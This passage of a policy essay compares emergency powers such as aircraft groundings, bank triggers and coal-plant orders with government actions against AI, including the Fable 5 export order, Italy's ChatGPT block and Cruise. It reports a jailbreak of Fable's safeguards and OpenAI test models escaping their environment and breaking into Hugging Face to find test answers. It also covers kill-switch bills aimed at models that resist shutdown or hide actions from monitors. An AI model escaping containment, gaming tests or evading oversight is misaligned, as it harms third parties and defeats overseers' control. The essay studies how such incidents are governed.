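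A new model, the 737 MAX, crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and again in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, after nearly every other country had done so. Until then the agency had publicly defended letting it fly, even though an unfinished estimate by one of its engineers put the risk of deaths at 13 times the FAA's own limit, KTVZ reported. Some FAA engineers had recommended grounding the aircraft, but officials at headquarters and in Seattle had decided against it, according to a report by the Transportation Department's inspector general that Shepardson described for Reuters.

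Officials told the inspector general that they had wanted better data, and AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* says their emails support this. The first flight data from Ethiopia arrived on 11 March, but officials had trouble interpreting it. They were frustrated that other countries had acted before anyone had data linking the two crashes. The FAA's *Statement On The Temporary Grounding Of Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2019) cites new evidence from the crash site and refined satellite data. In its testimony to Congress that May, *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019), the FAA defended "fact-based, data-driven decision making" as the principle behind its response.

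The defence is sincere, but it sets the bar too high. Two crashes of a new model within five months were already evidence. Suppose that modern jets have one fatal crash in every 3 million flights and that the MAX had made 500,000. The expected number of crashes would be about 0.17, and the chance of two or more would be

1 − e^(−0.17) × (1 + 0.17) ≈ 1.2 percent

A sound aircraft would therefore have had such a record only about one time in 80. That doesn't prove a common cause, but officials didn't need proof to justify a pause of a few days. Like the NRC staff at Davis-Besse, they wanted near-certainty before acting. They may also have suspected that a pause would not stay short. The actual grounding lasted 20 months and cost Boeing more than $20 billion.

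On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off. Nobody died. The next day the FAA grounded about 171 aircraft with the same kind of panel.

| | March 2019 | January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Time from latest accident to US order | Three days | About one day |
| Deaths | 346 in two crashes | None |
| Evidence on the first day | Wreckage and unclear flight data | A missing panel on an aircraft that had landed |
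| Way back into service | New software and training, after 20 months | Inspection and any repairs, from late January |

The later order was easier to issue. Officials could see which part had failed and which other aircraft had it, and they expected each inspection to take only a few hours. The grounding still lasted almost three weeks because the FAA had to settle how airlines should inspect the panels. The FAA also had a stronger reason to hurry, because people remembered that it had lagged behind other countries in 2019. Either the evidence or the fear of blame could explain the speed, and two cases are too few to tell which did.

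Formal guidance may have helped too. The inspector general had found weaknesses in how the FAA assessed risk after accidents and recommended that the agency write down how it makes urgent decisions such as groundings. The FAA agreed, according to HSToday.

### Rules that oblige a regulator to act

Congress tried to take away bank regulators' choice about whether to act. In the 1980s, regulators had let many insolvent savings institutions keep operating, and the eventual losses grew. A 1991 law created *prompt corrective action*, which requires regulators to take set steps as a bank's capital falls. Capital is roughly what the owners would have left if the bank sold its assets and paid its debts. The law relies on *mandatory triggers*, measurable conditions that require the regulator to act once they are met.

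The table gives the main thresholds as they stood during the financial crisis that began in 2007. (Banks also had to meet two ratios that give riskier assets more weight, and the last row uses a narrower definition of capital.)

| Category | Capital as a share of assets | Required step |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% to 5% | None, apart from limits on some deposits |
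| Undercapitalised | Below 4% | Bank must limit its growth and submit a plan to restore capital |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | Regulator must also impose a measure such as a sale of shares or new management |
| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less | Regulator must have the bank taken over within 90 days, unless it and the FDIC agree on something better |

Regulators did use the power the rule gave them. More than 400 American banks failed between 2008 and 2011. But GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) found that every bank that went through these steps for lack of capital and then failed cost the deposit insurance fund money. As a share of the banks' assets, the losses were similar to those at failed banks that never went through the steps. Regulators told GAO that the rule had still helped them close banks in an orderly way and had encouraged others to raise capital.

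GAO explained that capital is a lagging indicator, which usually falls only after a bank's loans and earnings have deteriorated. Suppose a bank has $1,000 million in assets and $50 million in capital, and its borrowers then become unable to repay $60 million. The bank is already insolvent by $10 million, but it recognises the losses at $10 million a quarter.

| Quarters after the losses | Reported capital | Reported assets | Ratio | Category |
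|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50 million | $1,000 million | 5.0% | Well capitalised |
| 1 | $40 million | $990 million | 4.0% | Adequately capitalised |
| 2 | $30 million | $980 million | 3.1% | Undercapitalised |
| 3 | $20 million | $970 million | 2.1% | Significantly undercapitalised |
| 4 | $10 million | $960 million | 1.0% | Critically undercapitalised |

The regulator could follow the rule perfectly and still close the bank 15 months after it became insolvent. The bank could keep making bad loans in the meantime. It also has a reason to delay recognising its losses, because its own accounts determine when the trigger is met. Before 2013, mine operators could similarly postpone a pattern notice by contesting violations.

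Silicon Valley Bank, a more recent example, still counted as well capitalised at the end of 2022. Its capital ratio left out about $15 billion of unrealised losses on bonds it planned to hold until they matured, almost as much as its entire equity. The bank failed in March 2023, before the rule had required any action.

A trigger can use earlier signs of trouble, and GAO suggested that regulators consider some, such as a bank's earnings or loan quality. But earlier signs are less reliable. Many banks that lend heavily to property developers never fail, so a rule that restricted all of them would produce more needless orders. A sensible design might require only a mild step, such as an extra inspection, when an early indicator worsens, and reserve closure for banks that fail the capital test.

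### Emergency orders for power plants

The Department of Energy was already using its emergency power over electricity when the second Trump administration found a new purpose for it. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act of 1935 lets the department order a plant to generate electricity during a war or an emergency such as a sudden shortage. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) lists 16 events between 2000 and 2024 that led to such orders, including hurricanes, heat waves and the California energy crisis. It lists 23 more between January 2025 and the end of September 2026.

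Many of the recent orders were conventional. Grid operators asked for help during heat waves and winter storms, and the orders lasted a few days. But in May 2025 the Department of Energy ordered two old power plants to stay open just before their owners planned to close them, apparently without a request from the grid operators. It later issued orders for five more plants, and six of the seven burn coal. By 13 November 2026 the department had issued 31 orders, including renewals, to keep the seven plants available, according to the Congressional Research Service and the department's *2025 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2025) and *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026).

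The statute had not changed, but in April 2025 President Trump had told the department to use every lawful means, including section 202(c), to keep plants it judged critical to the grid from closing.

The longest legal dispute concerns J.H. Campbell, a Michigan coal plant that Consumers Energy planned to close on 31 May 2025. State regulators and the regional grid operator had approved the closure after finding that other sources would more than replace the plant's output. Eight days before the planned closure, the Department of Energy declared an emergency in parts of the Midwest, citing "a shortage of electric energy, a shortage of facilities" to generate it, and other causes, according to its *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2025).

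The department published a forecast that July to support its wider policy. It estimated that the country could be short of power for 817 hours a year by 2030, up from 8.1, if plants retired as planned. The department acknowledged that grid operators would not let this happen in practice. The figure showed how much growth in demand, partly from data centres, the grid could not serve without more supply.

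The department's opponents argued that a risk several years away was not an emergency. The department's own 1981 rules told utilities to solve long-term problems themselves. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, objected that the orders overrode ordinary planning and markets. Michigan was also worried about the cost. In May 2026 a lawyer for Consumers Energy put the net cost of keeping Campbell open at $43 million so far, Inside Climate News reported, and opponents gave much higher estimates. By November the company had spent more than $300 million, according to Walton (2026), in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*. The $43 million figure is probably lower mainly because it subtracts income from selling the plant's electricity.

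Spending $43 million to keep the plant as insurance would be worthwhile if a severe blackout would cost $5 billion and the plant reduced the chance of one by about 0.9 percentage points. But state regulators and the grid operator had already weighed the plant's reliability benefits and decided that the region could do without it.

In September 2026, a federal appeals court sided with Michigan in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026). The three D.C. Circuit judges held that, to use its emergency power, the department must identify a risk of substantial harm from a power shortage that calls for immediate action by the department itself rather than by the states. A coal plant retirement that state regulators had planned for years did not qualify. The judges also noted that the government had previously used the power only for short-term crises. The Supreme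 Court had similarly treated OSHA's past restraint as a sign that its emergency power was narrow. The D.C. Circuit judges warned that the department's reading of "emergency" would invite "frequent federal interventions", according to Howland (2026), in *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*.

The decision had little immediate effect. It cancelled only the first Campbell order, which had expired more than a year earlier and which the department had already replaced five times. The department renewed its orders for three other plants within two weeks of the decision, and issued a seventh for Campbell on 13 November. In October it asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Cedar News' *Energy Department Asks Full Court to Rehear Michigan Coal Case* (2026). A group of states led by West Virginia supported a rehearing, arguing that the ruling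 limited the department "at a hard moment for the grid" (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*).

In 2015, Congress limited orders that conflict with environmental law to 90 days, but the department can renew them. If a court takes 16 months to rule, the department can issue five or six 90-day orders before a judge decides whether the first was lawful. A short time limit does little to restrain officials who can keep renewing an order, unless courts can review renewals quickly.

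### What changed, and what the cases can't prove

In three of the four cases, officials used a power differently before any legislature had changed it.

| | Law | Evidence | Incentives | People in charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mines, 2011 | Statute unchanged, rules eased only in 2013 | New screening criteria | Anger over 29 deaths and a critical audit | New agency head since 2009 |
| Boeing 737-9, 2024 | Grounding power unchanged | Clear within a day | Memory of the 2019 delay | New administrator since 2023 |
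| Banks, after 1991 | New duty to act | Capital ratios that lagged | Less room for leniency | Changed over time |
| Power plants, 2025 | Unchanged | Disputed forecasts | President wanted plants kept open | New administration |

New leaders and new incentives can therefore bring an old power into use, but they don't ensure that officials use it well. MSHA's leaders used the mine power against the kind of operator Congress had in mind, but the energy secretary used the electricity power to address a problem that, according to the appeals court, Congress had left to the states.

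These cases can't show how often any of the four routes works, because the list includes only powers that officials eventually used. Suppose there are 100 unused powers and a disaster occurs in the field that 80 of them cover. Officials then begin using eight of those 80 and two of the other 20, or 10 percent of each group. Someone who studied only the ten powers in use would find that a disaster had come before eight of them, and might wrongly conclude that disasters bring powers into use.

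Comparisons within one agency are more informative because they include occasions when little happened. Fatal mine accidents occurred in both 2006 and 2010, but MSHA enforced pattern notices only after the second, so a disaster was evidently not enough to bring the power into use. The two Boeing groundings involved the same agency and almost the same aircraft, but the evidence, the likely cost and the agency's reputation all differed. A stronger test would start with a list of disasters, chosen without knowing what regulators did next, and count how many led officials to use a previously unused power.

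## What happened when governments stopped AI systems?

On 12 June 2026 the U.S. Commerce Department forced Anthropic, a leading AI developer, to withdraw its two most powerful models over a suspected danger, three days after their release. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the U.S. government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day. Less than six weeks later, Anthropic's competitor OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into another company's systems. There is no public sign that any official considered ordering a halt in response.

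### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's Mythos models are unusually good at finding flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. In April 2026 the company gave the first of them only to selected organisations, so they could repair their systems before criminals found the same flaws. On 9 June it released a newer model in two forms. Mythos 5 again went only to trusted partners, while Claude Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards against misuse, went to the public.

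Researchers at Amazon soon found a *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

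| Date in 2026 (Eastern Time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Jassy tells Bessent about the jailbreak |
| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the export-control letter |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Both models are offline for everyone |
| 26 June | Commerce lets selected organisations use Mythos 5 again |
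| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public |

The two sides disagree about how much notice Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic said that the company heard of a "national security threat" on the 1 pm call but got no details. By either account, the letter came less than a day after the first warning.

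The letter, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to the models, including foreign nationals in the United States and on the company's own staff. It set no end date and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The letter did not order a shutdown, but the requirement took effect at once and Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so the company cut off access for everyone.

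### What the evidence showed

Lutnick said there was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Freifeld's (2026) Reuters report on the letter. He did not explain why he thought so. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of one possible jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

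The government's public case came mostly from unnamed officials and from David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and a long-standing critic of Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports Sacks's claim that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that the administration imposed the controls reluctantly. Anthropic had itself said that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release, so officials could fairly ask why a hole in Fable's safeguards was tolerable. The warning also came from Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and had little obvious reason to exaggerate. According to We Got This Covered, a White House official told Politico that the National Security Agency (NSA) had verified Amazon's findings.

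Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It said that testers, including the U.S. and British governments, had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a *universal* jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of dangerous abilities. It argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so the same standard would stop nearly all new models. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

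The public evidence favours Anthropic on the narrow technical question of whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything new. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company reported that Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then found that eight other models, some much weaker and two of them OpenAI's, could all produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and had read Amazon's report, thought the government's response was far out of proportion. More than 100 cybersecurity and technology policy experts signed an open letter defending the models. Fortune (2026) reported that others suspected Anthropic of recklessness and gave the government some benefit of the doubt. If the NSA did verify the findings, that shows only that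 the jailbreak worked.

Whether attackers have alternatives is important because it limits how much harm a withdrawal can prevent. Let s be the share of the danger that disappears along with the model. With p, M and F again standing for the chance of a disaster, its cost and the cost of the order, a withdrawal is worthwhile when

p × s × M > F

Suppose that withdrawing a model costs $200 million, and that leaving it available carries a 5 percent chance of an attack that does $10 billion of harm. If attackers have no alternative, the withdrawal prevents $500 million of expected harm. If they could do the same with another model four times out of five, it prevents only $100 million, which is less than it costs.

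The government's best answer is that Fable's safeguards restricted access to a much stronger model. Someone who had bypassed them once might have got further with more effort, and officials who had known about the problem for a day could not rule that out. This is a good argument for a short pause while experts checked, and officials did ask for a voluntary withdrawal first. It is a weaker argument for an open-ended order, and it hardly applies to Mythos 5. Trusted partners already had that model with fewer safeguards, so bypassing Fable's safeguards gave them nothing.

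A separate worry, about Chinese access, may explain why the order covered both models. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive the earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company cut off a telecommunications firm soon after officials asked. News reports named SK Telecom, which denied any link. The NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. Lutnick's stated ground, diversion to foreign intelligence services, fits the worry about China better than the jailbreak. But an Anthropic spokesperson said officials never mentioned Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak, so the company had no chance to address it.

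### Does using a model count as exporting it?

The Commerce Department can privately notify a company, in an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence for a particular export, without first seeking public comment. It has regularly used these letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to specific Chinese buyers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains. The June letter was far broader because it covered foreign nationals everywhere.

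American law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But people who use Fable send it questions and get answers without ever seeing its source code or *weights*, the billions of numbers that make up the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this a release is "a considerable stretch", partly because the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

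Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal framework plausible on its face. A model's answer could count as controlled technology if it helped someone build tools for cyberattacks. But to justify barring all foreign access on that basis, the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards didn't work, which was the point in dispute. He also notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

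Officials chose this route days after expressly ruling out a more direct one, mandatory licensing, in an executive order of 2 June that set up a voluntary scheme for testing new models. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads export controls at the Commerce Department, later told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the June letter and did not need to. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of the House had already asked Lutnick whether he had skipped an interagency and public notice process that the statute required. They also asked for the technical evaluations and the criteria for lifting the controls.

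No court ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company that used Anthropic's models, sued the government on 23 June. It dropped the case after access returned, as its lawyers noted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The letter Anthropic received included instructions for applying for a licence, whereas the FDA has to offer food companies a prompt hearing.

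### The earlier ban on Anthropic

Many observers suspected retaliation because the government had already punished Anthropic that year. The company wanted its Pentagon contract to bar using its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain. They told all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

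In August, federal judge Rita Lin ruled that the designation was unlawful and that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Lin called the government's record justifying its actions "slim". The ban was narrower than a shutdown because the public could still use Anthropic's models, but it is the clearest AI example of officials using a strong power on weak grounds.

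The June order is harder to classify. Hegseth publicly celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic, while Sacks denied any connection with the earlier dispute. An administration official told Axios that people who had argued for giving Anthropic another chance felt betrayed (*They screwed us*, 2026). Yet Amazon's warning was real, and the government had known in advance about Fable's release and had not objected, though Anthropic says it had explicit approval. Later in June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, so Anthropic was not the only company under pressure. Officials probably had a sincere security concern and also trusted Anthropic less than they would have another company.

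### Eighteen days without the models

Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. The loss was probably modest for most of them, because Fable had been public for only three days and Anthropic's older models stayed available. Businesses that had already built the new model into their products had more work to do. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised them to find every internal tool that might call either model, and warned that even companies with only American staff could face interruptions.

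The organisations using Mythos 5 to repair their software lost a model that was harder to replace. CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, argued that an order meant to stop cyberattacks had hurt the people who defend against them. Some European lawmakers called the US government's ability to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to develop its own AI. Because Americans lost the models too, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thought the order was more likely a disputed safety measure carried out "through the wrong instrument".

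On 26 June Lutnick let listed organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, as well as Anthropic's foreign employees. About 100 organisations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Four days later he withdrew the controls entirely.

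In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. It had also trained a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also interrupts harmless coding work more often, so the settlement still inconveniences users. Anthropic reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If they thought that of the old ones, it is hard to justify the order by saying that Fable was unsafe.

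The detailed terms remain secret. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by lawyers at Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion, points out that Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls but set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Anthropic's commitments go well beyond the jailbreak, since they cover models it has not yet built. As in the European competition cases, a company that wants to end a dispute quickly may accept more than the law could have required.

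The order also made later threats more credible. When asked whether the government could make the next developer co-operate, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal". *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not quite optimal when discussing the limits on GPT-5.6. Those limits are only suggestive evidence that other companies had taken note of the order, because OpenAI might have accepted them anyway.

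### No order in July

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the test's answers. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, 2026) calls it the first publicly confirmed case of AI models compromising an uninvolved organisation's systems on their own from start to finish. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face detected and stopped it. OpenAI found evidence of the escape only on 18 or 19 July and disclosed it on 21 July.

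The federal response was mild. A White House official told Reuters that the president's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation (*White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*, 2026). The power to order a halt came up only in Congress, where members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act that week.

Reporting laws did little more. No federal law required OpenAI to report the incident. Mission Local reported that a California official told a hearing in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under the state's AI safety law. The Institute for Law & AI found it far from clear whether the laws of California, New York and Illinois applied. The Next Web noted in *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* that European duties begin only when a company puts a model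 on the market, and that OpenAI said an unreleased research model was mainly responsible. Fortune (2026) reported that the European Commission was meanwhile adding 38 people to the office that oversees AI companies.

Officials had some good reasons not to issue an emergency order. The attack had ended eight days before the public heard about it, so an order issued after that could not have stopped it. The export-control letter would also have been a poor tool. It might have kept OpenAI's foreign staff away from the research model, but American staff could have kept testing it.

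But an order could still have helped prevent another break-in. Officials could not know in July whether OpenAI's other tests were secure, and a temporary halt to that kind of testing would have barely affected the public, because no customer was using the research model. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar break-ins soon afterwards. In August OpenAI paused some internal work on a later model, Astra, until it had stronger security controls, according to Fortune (2026). Astra's hacking ability prompted that pause, but the company evidently thought pausing could be useful.

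We can't tell why officials treated the two cases differently, because the cases differ in several ways and any one of them might explain it. Anthropic's model was public, while OpenAI's main one was not. Officials knew of the jailbreak while people could still use it, but they apparently learned of the break-in afterwards. Anthropic had also fallen out with the administration.

### ChatGPT in Italy

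Italy's data protection authority stopped ChatGPT in 2023 under a general privacy law. On 20 March, a fault in the service exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. Ten days later, the authority used its power under European Union law to impose an immediate temporary limit, ordering OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It found that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI, which faced a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide turnover if it did not comply, blocked users in Italy.

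On 11 April the authority published its conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to explain its use of data, let people object to it, and add an age check, though some of these steps had later deadlines. The service returned on 28 April, after about four weeks offline. In December 2024 the authority fined the company €15 million. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal.

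The effect on users seems to have been brief. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools to bypass the block also rose, which reduced the disruption to users but made the order less effective.

### Cruise in California

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

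California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, with immediate effect. It said that the vehicles were unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, either of which is grounds for suspension under its rules. The department said that Cruise had not shown it the part of the video in which the taxi dragged the woman, and that the department had obtained the full recording on 13 October. Cruise disagreed. Lawyers hired by the company later concluded that staff had tried to play the whole video, that a poor internet connection had probably interfered, and that nobody had pointed out the dragging.

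The suspension was formally reversible, and Cruise could still test cars with a human at the wheel. But two days later the company stopped its driverless cars across the country. Its chief executive resigned in November, it cut about a quarter of its staff in December, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business a year after that. Cruise never got its driverless permits back. The accident and the dispute over the video also contributed to this outcome by damaging trust in the company. Passengers lost little, because ordinary taxis and a competing driverless service, Waymo, kept running.

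### What a handful of cases can support

| | ChatGPT, 2023 | Cruise, 2023 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Privacy regulator | Vehicle regulator | Commerce Secretary |
| What officials had to show | Apparent breach of data protection law | Unsafe vehicles or misleading safety information | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence |
| Time from trigger to order | 10 days | 22 days, or 11 from the full video | About one day |
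| Conditions for return | Published | Company had to satisfy the department | Negotiated in private |
| Length | About four weeks | Permanent in effect | 18 days |
| Who else lost out | Users in Italy | Staff and some passengers | Users worldwide, including cyber defenders |

The specialised regulator took the longest and had the firmest evidence: an injured person and a recording. The Commerce Department was the fastest and disclosed the least. This fits the idea that substitute powers are quicker because they have fewer safeguards. But Lutnick may also have hurried because he thought attackers could use the jailbreak immediately, while the privacy regulator faced no such deadline.

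Governments have stopped other AI services since 2025, mostly over privacy or harmful content. Italy's privacy regulator acted against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025, and South Korea halted new downloads of its app for about ten weeks starting that February. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, because people were using it to make sexual images of real women and children. So some governments do use their power to stop AI services. But as with most older powers, nobody has counted how often governments could have used it and didn't. The public knows about the July break-in only because the companies involved disclosed it.

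The June order showed that an American official can remove a leading AI model from worldwide use within hours, without publishing evidence or relying on a statute written for the purpose. One case is not enough to tell how often officials would do this or whether they would usually be right.

These cases also don't show what happens when a company refuses, because OpenAI, Cruise and Anthropic all obeyed. Even if the three were a random sample, they would be too few to rule out that most companies would refuse. If companies refused 63 percent of such orders, there would still be about a 5 percent chance (0.37³) that three in a row complied. All three companies also controlled the systems they had to stop. DeepSeek had published the weights of its models, so people could keep running their own copies whatever a regulator did to the app.

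## Would the proposed AI emergency powers be used?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced two AI models offline under a law about exports. Later that year, members of Congress and Anthropic proposed powers designed to stop dangerous models, but none had become law by early December. The European Union already has such a power. Judging by how older powers have been used, American officials would probably use the AI Kill Switch Act only after a visible incident, and would keep using export controls for dangers they spotted before one. The bill that Anthropic circulated would be even harder to use against a company that resisted.

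### What each power would allow

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. In August, Lieu said Congress needed to pass the bill that year because AI models were already hacking other companies (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

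Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, companies would have to be able to cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut a model down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do any of these things after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. But first the Secretary would have to determine that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

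- The model interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The model hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- The model did something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in damage.
- The model pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss of control.

Only the third requires any harm. None of them counts if it happens during structured testing.

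An order would have to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring companies to build in milder steps, such as slowing the model's responses, disabling one capability, or moving essential services to an older version. These steps are meant for a "credible risk" of an incident. But the part of the bill on these steps covers what companies must be able to do, and the power to give orders begins only once an incident has occurred.

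The bill covers a model only if it took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, the company offers it to others, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Officials could revise these definitions annually. An unreleased model has no outside users and earns nothing, so the research model mainly responsible for the July break-in might not have been covered even if it had escaped outside a test.

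A company that defied an order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. The maximum for breaking the bill's other requirements is $2 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Even the larger fine might not deter a company whose model brings in more than $7.3 billion a year. That is more than $20 million a day, so the company might lose less by paying than by obeying. But the Attorney General could also sue, and few companies would defy a judge.

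Senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz (who chairs the Commerce Committee) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) spent September negotiating a broader bill that would require companies to design their models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the government could block the release of models it considered unsafe, and that companies could challenge that decision in federal court. The Commerce Secretary could also demand proof of a company's precautions and send government auditors to test its products, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a Reuters story. The negotiators had not agreed on how much power the government would have.

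By the end of the month the talks had stalled. Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Newsquawk (2026), citing the news site Punchbowl, reported that the senators had been close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. Even if a bill passed, President Trump might not sign it, because he has said that existing powers are adequate.

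In June, Anthropic published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which called for independent evaluation of advanced models. According to Quartz (2026), the framework would give the government legal authority to block or delay deployments that posed catastrophic risks. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) compared the framework to aviation regulation and contrasted it with an OpenAI plan under which the evaluator could not block a model.

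In October, a draft bill leaked that Anthropic had been sharing with congressional offices. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the journalist Shakeel Hashim in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from any evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and would also have to consider how much a block would harm the developer, its users and the public.

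*Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described how the leak put Anthropic on the defensive. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, replied that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used" when it is needed. He promised to revise the section on overriding state laws but promised only further discussion on blocking models, according to the statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

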